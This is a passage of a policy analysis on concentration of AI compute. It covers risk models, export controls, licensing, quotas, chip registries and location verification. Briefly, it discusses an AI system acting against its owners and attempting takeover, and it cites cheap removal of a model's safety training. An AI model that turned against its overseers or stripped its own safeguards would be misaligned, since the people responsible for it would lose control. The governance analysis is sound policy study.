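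The rule could also fail if the cloud offer is poor. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved tools, where governments see less of what they do. Subsidised, monitored cloud services would keep more of these people where governments can see them. The price and reliability of that access therefore matter for safety as well as fairness, because a researcher who cannot get compute legally may turn to the untracked chips that Barnett fears.

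Control of compute can be spread without spreading out the chips. The chips could stay in a few monitored data centres, but the largest jobs would need approval from several independent key holders. The owner would then no longer make the final decision on those jobs.

### A small model of the two risks

A simple calculation helps to show where the two sides really disagree. Suppose n holders have equal amounts of compute. Over some fixed period, each has a probability p of causing a catastrophe through misuse, accident or theft, independently of the others. A single holder has a probability q of using its monopoly to seize lasting power. Assume that this second risk falls to q/n when there are n holders, since each has rivals that can resist it. The probability of at least one disaster is then

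R(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ(1 − q/n)

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) also uses simple multiplicative models to find which quantities matter most, rather than to estimate the risk precisely. The numbers below are likewise invented, with q set at 10% and three different assumptions about p.

| Number of holders | p = 1% for each | p = 0.1% for each | p = 1% divided by n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 10.1% | 10.9% |
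| 3 | 6.2% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 30 | 26.3% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.6% | 1.1% |

If each holder is equally dangerous however many there are, a handful is safer than either one or a hundred. For small probabilities the total is roughly np + q/n, which is lowest when

n = √(q/p)

That gives about three holders when p is 1% and ten when it is 0.1%. Because of the square root, making every holder a hundred times safer allows only ten times as many holders.

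The last column assumes that a holder with a tenth of the compute is only a tenth as dangerous, so spreading compute always helps. Whether it helps in practice depends largely on how much compute a catastrophe requires. Dividing a huge cluster removes the danger if a catastrophe takes the whole cluster, but if a few chips and a downloaded model are enough, each new holder adds almost as much risk as a single holder of all the compute.

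The assumption that rivals hold each other back matters just as much. If one developer used AI to improve its own AI so quickly that the others could no longer resist it, adding more holders would hardly reduce the risk of a takeover and would mostly add chances of misuse. Drago and Laine similarly argue that an AI system acting against its owners would find it harder to take over a world in which others also had strong AI, unless it could improve itself extremely fast.

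The two risks can also depend on different numbers of holders. The five largest frontier developers have a concentration index of about 2,200, which corresponds to between four and five equal holders (10,000 divided by 2,200). With five equal holders and p at 1%, the total risk is 6.8%. But all five developers are American. If the US government could command all of them, something could still go wrong in five places, but there would be only one actor to restrain, and the total risk would rise to 14.4%.

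The model treats both disasters as equally bad, which many people would reject. Someone who considers a permanent dictatorship four times as bad as the typical misuse catastrophe should want twice as many holders, while someone who thinks misuse could kill everyone should want fewer. Racing raises p because developers cut corners. The problem Barnett describes would also raise p. If a government could stop nine out of ten dangerous projects when chips were in monitored data centres but only half when they were scattered, the remaining risk from each holder would be five times as high, and the best number of holders would fall by more than half.

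Laws and institutions can change both p and q without changing the number of holders. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is "automatically safe" and that the result depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions. If real outside control lowered a monopoly's q from 10% to 1%, then with p at 1%, one would be the safest number of holders in this model. But people who favor spreading control worry that a single holder could be strong enough to ignore its overseers.

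### Strong models without many chips

Open-weight models can spread capability without moving any chips, and the best are not far behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds that on 3 December the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

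These figures may somewhat understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* measured a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily train on. The comparisons also include only closed models that the public can buy, so the lag behind developers' internal models is greater. Even a short lag matters when progress is fast. At the doubling rate Mozilla reported, the length of tasks that closed models can handle grows about one and a half times in 93 days.

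Ergo shows how much hardware such a model needs. It has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.1 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone fill 14 chips. Two standard servers, with 16 chips in total, leave some memory for running the model. One server with eight of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would also be enough, and the chips would cost roughly $300,000. A university or a criminal gang could afford that, though few households could. Smaller open models run on ordinary servers, and Gomes considers them one of the most practical ways for countries without their own GPUs to gain AI capacity.

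Running a model at scale takes far more chips than just running it. At a tenth of top speed, those 16 H100s could support about 290 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. A million agents would take 55,000 chips. For this reason, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that releasing a model's parameters is not the same as spreading its capabilities on a large scale. Most people cannot afford the clusters needed, and governments can intervene at those clusters.

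Breaking into a computer system may take only a few AI agents, while replacing a civil service would take millions. Open weights therefore increase the number of people who could carry out a small, skilled attack much more than the number who could rival a frontier developer's workforce. But they also make access to AI less exclusive, because a hospital or a small country can use a fairly recent model to find and fix its own security flaws. They also put downward pressure on the prices that closed developers charge.

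People who rely on open weights still depend on someone else to train the next model. A developer can stop publishing, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it. But no one can switch off a copy that a user has downloaded and runs on their own chips, a protection that cloud tenants lack. Because such copies can't be switched off, Barnett wants governments to act before a dangerous model is trained.

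## Can licences and caps limit how much compute one actor holds?

No law in the United States or the European Union limits how much compute a company may hold at home. US export control comes closest, since it limits how many AI chips buyers in other countries can get. In January 2025 the United States announced numerical caps for most countries and the companies in them, then dropped them before anyone had to comply. These caps remain the clearest example of how a government might ration compute, although they would have mainly restricted countries and firms that had little of it.

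### Four kinds of permission

People who call for "licensing" AI may mean any of four things.

| Permission | Who decides | What triggers it | What a refusal does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to train | A regulator, before the run starts | Planned training compute above a threshold | The run cannot start, but the developer keeps its chips | Proposed |
| Licence to run a large cluster | A regulator, before the owner builds it or switches it on | The number or total speed of linked chips | The owner cannot assemble or operate the cluster | Proposed |
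| Export licence | The exporting country's government | The chip's speed, its destination and the buyer's parent company | The chips never arrive | In force in the United States |
| Customer check | A cloud provider, under government rules | The customer's identity or the size of its order | The customer cannot rent from that provider | Partly in force |

A developer without a training licence can still use its chips for smaller models or for inference. A cluster licence comes closer to limiting holdings, but a firm could own many clusters that are each just below the size that needs a licence. An export licence does not affect chips a buyer already has, and a customer check limits only what a company can rent.

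### Laws with compute thresholds

Governments have so far used compute thresholds to decide which developers have safety duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Unless the developer successfully contests this, it must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

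California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also requires annual independent audits from 2028.

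A developer can meet all these duties and still buy as many chips as it can afford, and the laws don't require it to get permission before training. A training licence based on the same thresholds wouldn't cover cheap changes to finished models. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

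The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that issues export licences, began requiring licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and later added more countries. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the requirement worldwide a week before President Biden left office.

The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The rule covered every chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, plus some slower chips with high performance for their area.

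It sorted countries into three groups:

- Buyers based in the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, the UK and ten EU members, could have as many chips as they liked if they promised not to pass them on to restricted buyers.
- Buyers in China, Russia and 20 other countries under US arms embargoes, plus Macau, could expect a refusal. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists them all.
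- Buyers everywhere else faced caps. This middle group included India, Brazil, Singapore and the other 17 EU members, Poland among them.

Brazil shows how the caps would have worked. Chips could have reached the country by several routes, each with its own limit.

| Route into Brazil | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders by one buyer, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| All ordinary licensed buyers together, to the end of 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
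| The same, if Brazil signed a security agreement with Washington | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One company with "national" trusted status, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |
| One US or allied company with "universal" trusted status | 7% of its own total | 350,000 for a company of Google's size |

Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards Brazil's cap of 50,000. Chips belonging to companies with trusted status did not count either, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security gave that status only to data-centre owners that met strict security rules. The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes a company that first buys under ordinary licences, which count against the host country's cap, and then gains trusted status and its own allowance. The number of chips Brazil could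 import would therefore have depended on how many companies US officials granted trusted status.

The last row uses Google's holdings at the end of 2025, about 5 million H100-equivalents. With universal status, Google could have put seven times as many chips in Brazil as all the country's ordinary licensed buyers combined. It could also have put up to a quarter of its compute, or 1.25 million H100-equivalents, across the whole middle group.

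Brazil's cap was fixed at 50,000 H100s, about 0.25% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the world total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the same number of chips would be less than 0.04% of it by the end of 2027. Google's cap was 7% of its own compute, so it would have risen as that compute grew.

### Whose control would the rule have strengthened?

The bureau set the allowances for nationally trusted companies at a level it expected to be about 12 months behind the largest training clusters. In the second quarter of 2026 such a company could have had about 170,000 H100s in one country, a little over half the size of SpaceX's Colossus 1. Ordinary buyers faced a tighter cap. The caps would have kept Brazil behind American developers but still let it train large models. If Brazil had put all 50,000 H100s in a single cluster, it could have completed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two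 months.

Renting compute abroad would not have solved the problem for a Brazilian start-up. Data-centre owners in allied countries had to promise not to rent such a company enough compute to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The start-up could have rented that much in the United States, but the rule required a licence to export a closed model of that size, and the bureau would normally have refused one for Brazil.

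American companies faced no limit on how much compute they could hold in total, but those with universal status faced limits on where they could put it. They had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States, and at least three-quarters in the United States and the allied countries combined. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the benefit of universal status as spreading US and allied technology while "keeping frontier training at home".

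The rule would have strengthened the US government most, because every large chip sale outside the allied group would have needed some form of US approval. Hyperscalers would have gained the next most, because they could build in middle-group countries on terms that few local firms could match. *Computational Resource Control*, an analysis from the Indian defence institute IDSA, likewise concludes that the rule concentrated AI capability in the United States and its closest allies.

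There was a security reason for this. Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips, and the bureau argued that large clusters in loosely supervised places would make theft and smuggling easier. A cap limits how much can be stolen or smuggled from any one country. The same aim could justify a cap on any owner with weak security, including an American one, but the rule set no such cap.

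### Why Washington dropped it, and what replaced it

The Trump administration announced the end of the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Officials said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would have burdened American companies and offended "dozens of countries" by giving them second-tier status. The rule had divided the EU's single market, for example, into ten countries that could buy freely and 17 that could not. Industry and allied governments had also protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule that eventually replaced it.

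Officials stopped enforcing the rule at once but took 18 months to repeal it, and in the meantime it was unclear which parts still applied. On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that sales to Chinese-owned companies need a licence wherever the buyer is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. Trump administration officials disputed whether there had been a gap.

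The government also used its licensing power to bargain. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the United States received a 25% cut. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the review of licence applications for such sales. If a limit on holdings depends on one government's licences, that government can loosen it whenever it would rather use the licences for another purpose.

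The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the 2025 caps and the control on exporting closed models, and returned to licensing by country. It also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials thought chips sold there might end up in China. Companies with US headquarters are exempt in those five countries, as long as the seller reports the sale. American owners therefore still have an advantage, since a Brazilian cloud company needs a licence for chips that an American competitor can install in Brazil without one.

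### Customer checks at cloud providers

A company that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them. The November rule tries to prevent this by making chip exports depend on who will use the data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes this as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

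Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. At 40% of top speed, that many H100s could perform roughly 10²⁵ operations in a year, enough to reach the EU's threshold. To stay below the limit, a cloud provider has to find out who ultimately owns its customers and add up what they use.

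The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers above the limit after its chips have arrived, even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served them above the limit must get a licence within 90 days or risk restrictions on future exports. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements are contestable.

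The obvious way round the rule is to split an order among providers, because the limit applies to one data centre, or to several that share work over a network. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, for a total of 7,000, without its orders alone putting any provider over the limit. It would be hard to train one model on all these chips unless methods for training across distant sites improve. A regulator could detect the split order only by combining records from different providers.

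The Diffusion Rule treated cloud companies inside the United States differently. If a customer's parent company was outside the allied group and the customer wanted to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to take the model abroad. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. This would have given officials more control over the finished model than over the rental.

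Customer checks make cloud providers responsible for deciding whom to serve, and providers can be punished if they guess wrong. A cautious provider may therefore refuse a legitimate customer whose ownership is hard to trace. Large providers can afford the lawyers and investigators needed for these checks, while a small one may turn foreign customers away instead.

### Proposed caps

A cap on training and a cap on chips can have very different effects, even if they sound alike. The largest training run an owner can carry out is

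C = n × r × u × t

Here n is the number of chips, r is each chip's top speed, u is the fraction of that speed it achieves, and t is the length of the run in seconds. A limit on C therefore does little to limit n unless it also limits t.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) mentions 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster as figures that regulatory proposals often use. The cluster figure allows about 100,000 H100s, which at 40% of top speed would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in three days. An owner with 800 H100s could reach it in a year. Used together, the two limits would allow clusters far larger than the permitted training runs require.

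Barnett's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a draft agreement with better-matched limits in November 2025. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take almost five years to reach the training limit. But the draft mainly restricts unmonitored chips and large training runs, so one company could still own most of the chips in the monitored facilities.

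Al Ramiah and colleagues want a global "Compute Pause Button" that could stop all training above a threshold. Their plan combines production limits, usage quotas, export controls, customer checks and limits built into chips. They compare it to a tax system, in which the law sets the rates, employers withhold the tax and auditors check for cheating afterwards. Compute auditors would need a reliable record of who holds which chips. The plan is meant to prevent dangerous models, and it would give whoever ran the system the power to approve large clusters. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume that governments are ready to agree to this.

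In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The bill has not become law, and it mainly restricts what companies develop, so a hyperscaler could comply and keep its chips for other work.

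None of these plans would directly reduce the largest owner's share of compute. A quota on new chips could. Suppose no buyer may take more than a fraction q of the new compute each year, and the world's total grows by a factor g. If nobody retires any chips, an owner with a share s that always buys its full quota will have, after one year, a share of

s′ = (s + q(g − 1)) / g

Google had about 25% of AI compute at the end of 2025. If a quota limited it to 5% of new compute and total compute grew 2.6-fold a year, its share would fall to 13% after one year and 8% after two, though its own compute would more than double over the two years. If growth slowed to 30% a year, its share would still be 17% after two years. A quota therefore works best when total compute is growing fast, because it can then spread ownership quickly without anyone having to give up chips.

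Such a quota would be hard to write and to enact. It would have to cover the TPUs that Google designs for itself, perhaps by limiting what chip factories may make for each customer. It would also have to count leased compute, or it would hardly affect OpenAI, which rents most of its compute. An export agency could not impose a quota on purchases within the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is. Congress would have to pass a law restricting some of the country's richest companies at a time when many members of Congress worry about falling behind China.

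### Do licences protect the companies that already have them?

Critics of licensing argue that it protects established companies from new competitors. Much of the cost of a licence is the same for every applicant. Suppose the tests, staff and lawyers cost $5 million. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, or roughly $170 million at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, so the licence adds 3% to the cost of the run. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP it adds almost 30%. Waiting for a licence can hurt a newcomer more than these costs, because the newcomer may be paying for rented chips and has no older model to sell.

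Supporters of licensing reply that thresholds spare small firms, which is true of most companies today. A start-up that spends $1.7 million on a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP is below the EU and California thresholds, and California's heaviest duties also depend on revenue. A university that fine-tunes an open-weight model would also be exempt.

But a company that wants to challenge OpenAI will eventually cross the threshold and lose the exemption, and under a licensing system a regulator could reject its application. The existing laws are much less of an obstacle because a developer that accepts the duties can go ahead without waiting for approval.

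Better algorithms make the exemption harder to preserve. Even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett collected, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four years, which would cost $2 million at the same rental price. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the threshold as tests showed such progress. A regulator that did this would soon be licensing start-ups and universities. If it left the threshold alone, small firms would stay exempt, but so would some models as capable as those it had meant to control.

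The objection is weaker against a ceiling on holdings, because a ceiling restricts the largest owners first. It applies again if the rules treat current owners more generously. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Al Ramiah and colleagues use as one of their models, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons, while the other members agree never to get them. A compute treaty that gave today's largest owners permanent quotas based on what they already hold would favour them in a similar way.

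### Resistance from states and a "right to compute"

Some American politicians want to make limits on compute harder to pass. In April 2025 Montana became the first state to adopt a "right to compute" law. It requires any state government restriction on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. American courts apply a similar test to limits on free speech, and many laws fail it. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has since promoted a version for other states.

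A state right-to-compute law cannot block a federal export rule or an Act of Congress, but it matters because states have passed most of the binding American rules on frontier developers. A state with such a law could probably still require safety reports, since these don't stop anyone from using a computer. A training licence or a cap on chips would be open to challenge in court.

Supporters present the right to compute as protection for individuals against the government, but a law worded like Montana's would also protect a hyperscaler with a million chips. If a state tried to cap the hyperscaler's holdings to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, a court would have to decide whether that aim was a compelling interest and whether a milder rule would have been enough.

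## Can AI chips be tracked, and who should hold the records?

A government that wants to cap a company's chips first has to know how many the company holds, and no government is known to keep a full list. Epoch AI estimates ownership from revenue and prices, and export officials depend largely on what sellers and buyers tell them. A chip registry is a record of which AI chips exist, who holds them and where they are. Quotas on new chips, agreements to share compute and treaties against large training runs would all need one in some form.

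### From the factory to the scrapyard

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. Few factories make the chips, while a secret data centre can be hard to find and several small ones may be able to work on the same training run. A registry could follow each chip through five stages:

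1. **Manufacture.** The factory reports every working chip. Each chip has a serial number and a secret cryptographic key that never leaves it. The registry stores the serial number and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that a signed message came from that chip.
2. **Assembly.** The server maker, which often puts eight chips in one machine, reports which chips went into which server.
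3. **Delivery.** The data-centre owner confirms that the chips have arrived, and each chip signs a message to prove it. If nobody confirms a chip by a deadline, the registry lists it as missing.
4. **Resale.** The seller stays responsible for a chip until the buyer confirms receipt, much as with the registration papers of a used car.
5. **Scrapping.** An approved recycler destroys dead chips and reports their serial numbers. Without this step, an owner could declare a working chip broken and sell it.

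Officials could then draw up a balance at any date:

missing = made − found − destroyed

Suppose a factory has made 1,000,000 chips, owners and inspectors can account for 960,000, and recyclers have destroyed 25,000. The other 15,000 are only 1.5% of the total, but if they are H100s running at 40% of top speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in just over six months.

Chips already in use are harder to cover. If a registry had started with chips made from January 2026 onward, and global compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the registry would cover 62% of all compute after one year and 85% after two. But the 20 million H100-equivalents sold earlier would stay outside it until their owners registered or retired them, and anyone who wanted to build a secret cluster would try to buy those chips.

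### Where the records break off today

A chip designer knows its direct customers, but it knows less about who has the chips once those customers resell them or rent them out. US export controls assume that officials can check who uses a chip after the sale. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls themselves provide no way to do this.

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is the best-known recent case. US Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. Nvidia says it never received a formal warning. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that two House committees interviewed Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang for 11 hours in December 2026. According to the Republican majority's summary, he did not know or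 could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or what checks Nvidia had made. Nvidia had sales records, but neither it nor the government has shown a list of where each chip went.

Huang said that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, but he accepted that some Nvidia chips had ended up there. In May 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that buyers "monitor themselves very carefully". *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) presents these remarks alongside his Senate testimony of 3 December 2026, in which he described a vast supply chain with "sources of leakages".

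The best available estimate of chip smuggling into China is Epoch AI's, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Chinese companies owned roughly one million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, not counting smuggled chips. At the median, smuggling therefore increased their compute by about two-thirds. Across Epoch AI's range, the increase was between less than a third and more than 150%.

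The range is so wide partly because an outsider who guesses wrong about a single large buyer will get the total badly wrong. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts. If all of that money had been spent on Blackwell chips at $12,000 to $16,000 per H100-equivalent, it would have bought 830,000 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. The contracts do not show that any of these chips reached China.

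### Measuring distance by delay

Location verification is a technical or physical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. The version that needs no visit relies on the speed of light:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public key.

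Because the number is random, nobody can record an answer in advance. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance d from the server cannot exceed

d = c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km a second, and t is the round-trip time, halved because the signal travels both ways. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 300,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,500 km away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of c, which gives 1,000 km. The fibre figure is a better guide if nobody is cheating, but 1,500 km is the safe limit because a cheat could send the signal part of the way by radio. The true distance is usually much shorter than either figure, since cables take detours and the chip takes time to sign its reply.

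The places a 10-millisecond reply can rule out depend on where the server is. If the server is in Singapore, the reply rules out mainland China, since even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, but the chip could still be in Malaysia or much of Indonesia. If the server is in Seoul, the same reply would not rule out even Beijing, about 950 km away, unless it arrived within 6.3 milliseconds. Using several servers narrows the possible locations, because the chip must be within the maximum distance implied by each server's reply time.

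Someone trying to cheat the test can add delay but cannot remove it, so a fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, while a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away. A reply after 30 milliseconds is consistent with a chip 4,500 km away, or with one in the next town on a congested network. The server can repeat the test and use the fastest reply. A chip that never replies may be in China, in storage or switched off. The test therefore needs a registry of which chips should reply, and a rule on how long they may go without replying.

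A bigger weakness is that someone could extract the secret key from a chip. An ordinary computer beside the landmark server could then answer in the chip's place while the chip works in another country. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem, and think chips probably need better protection against tampering before anyone relies on the method. If every chip has its own key, a smuggler with 10,000 chips has to extract 10,000 keys, which is a serious obstacle for a criminal gang but less of one for a state or for anybody who finds a software flaw that works on all the chips.

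Even a perfect location test cannot show who is using a chip. For example, a Chinese developer could rent a cluster in Malaysia while every chip stayed at its registered location.

### Inspections and company certifications

Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips, read their serial numbers and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart say governments could start this immediately, with no new hardware, as long as the host lets the inspectors in.

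Inspectors do not have to check every chip. If a fraction f of the chips on the list are missing and they look for k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of chips are missing, checking 300 at random gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Those 300 checks cover 3% of the chips in a data centre with 10,000, and 0.3% in one with 100,000. At a site with 100 chips and one missing, inspectors would need to check 95 for the same chance.

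This makes scattered chips hard to inspect. If 100,000 chips were spread over a thousand sites, inspectors could still check whether 1% had disappeared by picking 300 at random, but they would have to visit about 260 sites to see them. Scher and Thiergart add a political reason to prefer centralised compute, that fewer governments have to agree to be monitored. However, both arguments concern where the chips are rather than who owns them, and a thousand owners who keep their chips in the same building are about as easy to inspect as one.

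*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post about a US bill on chip tracking, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections, which an owner could anticipate and prepare for by moving incriminating equipment. A smuggler with two sites could also show the same servers at both if the visits were a week apart. Requesting a signed reply from every chip at both sites at the same moment would expose this.

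The third method is certification, in which a company states that it still has all its chips. This is inexpensive and reveals little to outsiders, but the company may have a reason to lie. Certification works best for a large firm that has a lot to lose from a false statement and already keeps good inventories. A statement from a new cloud company with few assets and an unclear owner is much weaker evidence.

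### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original version would have required exported advanced chips to have location verification within 180 days of the act becoming law.

Later drafts gave companies and officials more options. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text proposed that July, let the Commerce Department choose among on-site audits, certifications, location checks through a landmark server and other methods. Only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries could use certification. A large American cloud company could therefore have met the requirement through certification in a country where a local competitor had to accept audits or location checks.

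The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version in March 2026. It kept the choice of methods, and Rehman quotes its main provisions:

- Within a year, exported chips must have a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The duty also applies when a chip changes hands inside a foreign country.
- Within a year, the department must issue a rule requiring reports when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is in a permitted place, or when there are signs of tampering.
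- Within two years, the department must assess stronger mechanisms, and it may then take up to two more years to require them.
- The department may choose to keep a record of where each exported advanced chip is and who uses it.

Rehman thinks these deadlines are far too long and that the record should be compulsory, because a future treaty could use it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois co-sponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* on 12 November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026),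 which relays the interview, adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

Foster's account is second-hand, but the association's objection is hard to sustain against the bill as a whole, since audits and certifications need no new technology. The objection is stronger against location checks. A chip that answers a ping is easy to build, but "we can do this" does not settle whether anyone can build one whose key a foreign intelligence service cannot extract.

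Nvidia has also begun to do some of this itself. On 30 November it said that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their GPUs. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Even if all of these were Blackwell chips, they would make up just over 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

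Congressional negotiators then included the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, whose text came out on 8 December 2026. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes "new requirements for businesses to track their chips" and a provision making the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The licence provision concerns the foreign tenants whom a location check cannot detect. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026) confirms that the act is one of three chip laws in the package, and that on 9 December the bill still had to pass the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers.

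The defence bill is a good one to attach these requirements to, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). If it becomes law in December with the March deadlines, exported chips would need a basic mechanism by the end of 2027, but stronger mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030.

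### Who gains from knowing where the chips are

Tracking chips helps spread control over AI compute only if it covers the companies that hold most of that compute. The Chip Security Act covers exports, and Nvidia's new requirement applies to cloud companies abroad, but most AI compute is in the United States and its largest owners are American. Both measures make sense against smuggling, but neither would give Congress the data it would need if it wanted to limit how much compute one American company could hold.

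Both also give more information to parties that already have a lot of influence. Suppose a Brazilian cloud company sells 2,000 chips to another Brazilian firm. Under the March text, American rules would apply to that sale, and officials in Washington who doubted the records could refuse the buyer's next export licence. The holder of a registry can decide whose records are good enough, but cannot use the registry to switch off a chip. Chips that refuse to work without approval are a separate design.

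| Who holds the registry | Main strength | Main gap | Leverage it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government | It can order companies to report and punish false entries | Chips outside its jurisdiction, and possibly its own secret projects | It can withhold chips from other countries and watch their capacity |
| One manufacturer | It knows the first buyer and can build keys into the chips | Chips from other makers | It can see how fast its customers are growing |
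| Several governments together | Each member can check the others | Countries that do not join | Members can delay decisions or block inspections |

Nvidia could build the most complete private registry, since its chips supply most of the world's AI compute, but the registry wouldn't cover Google's TPUs. Nvidia also has conflicts of interest, because it loses a sale each time its records expose a customer, and it invests in some of the cloud companies whose competitors would be reporting to it. Stanciuc reports that the Commerce Department's audits use Fleet Intelligence records, which gives the US government a check on the company that other governments lack.

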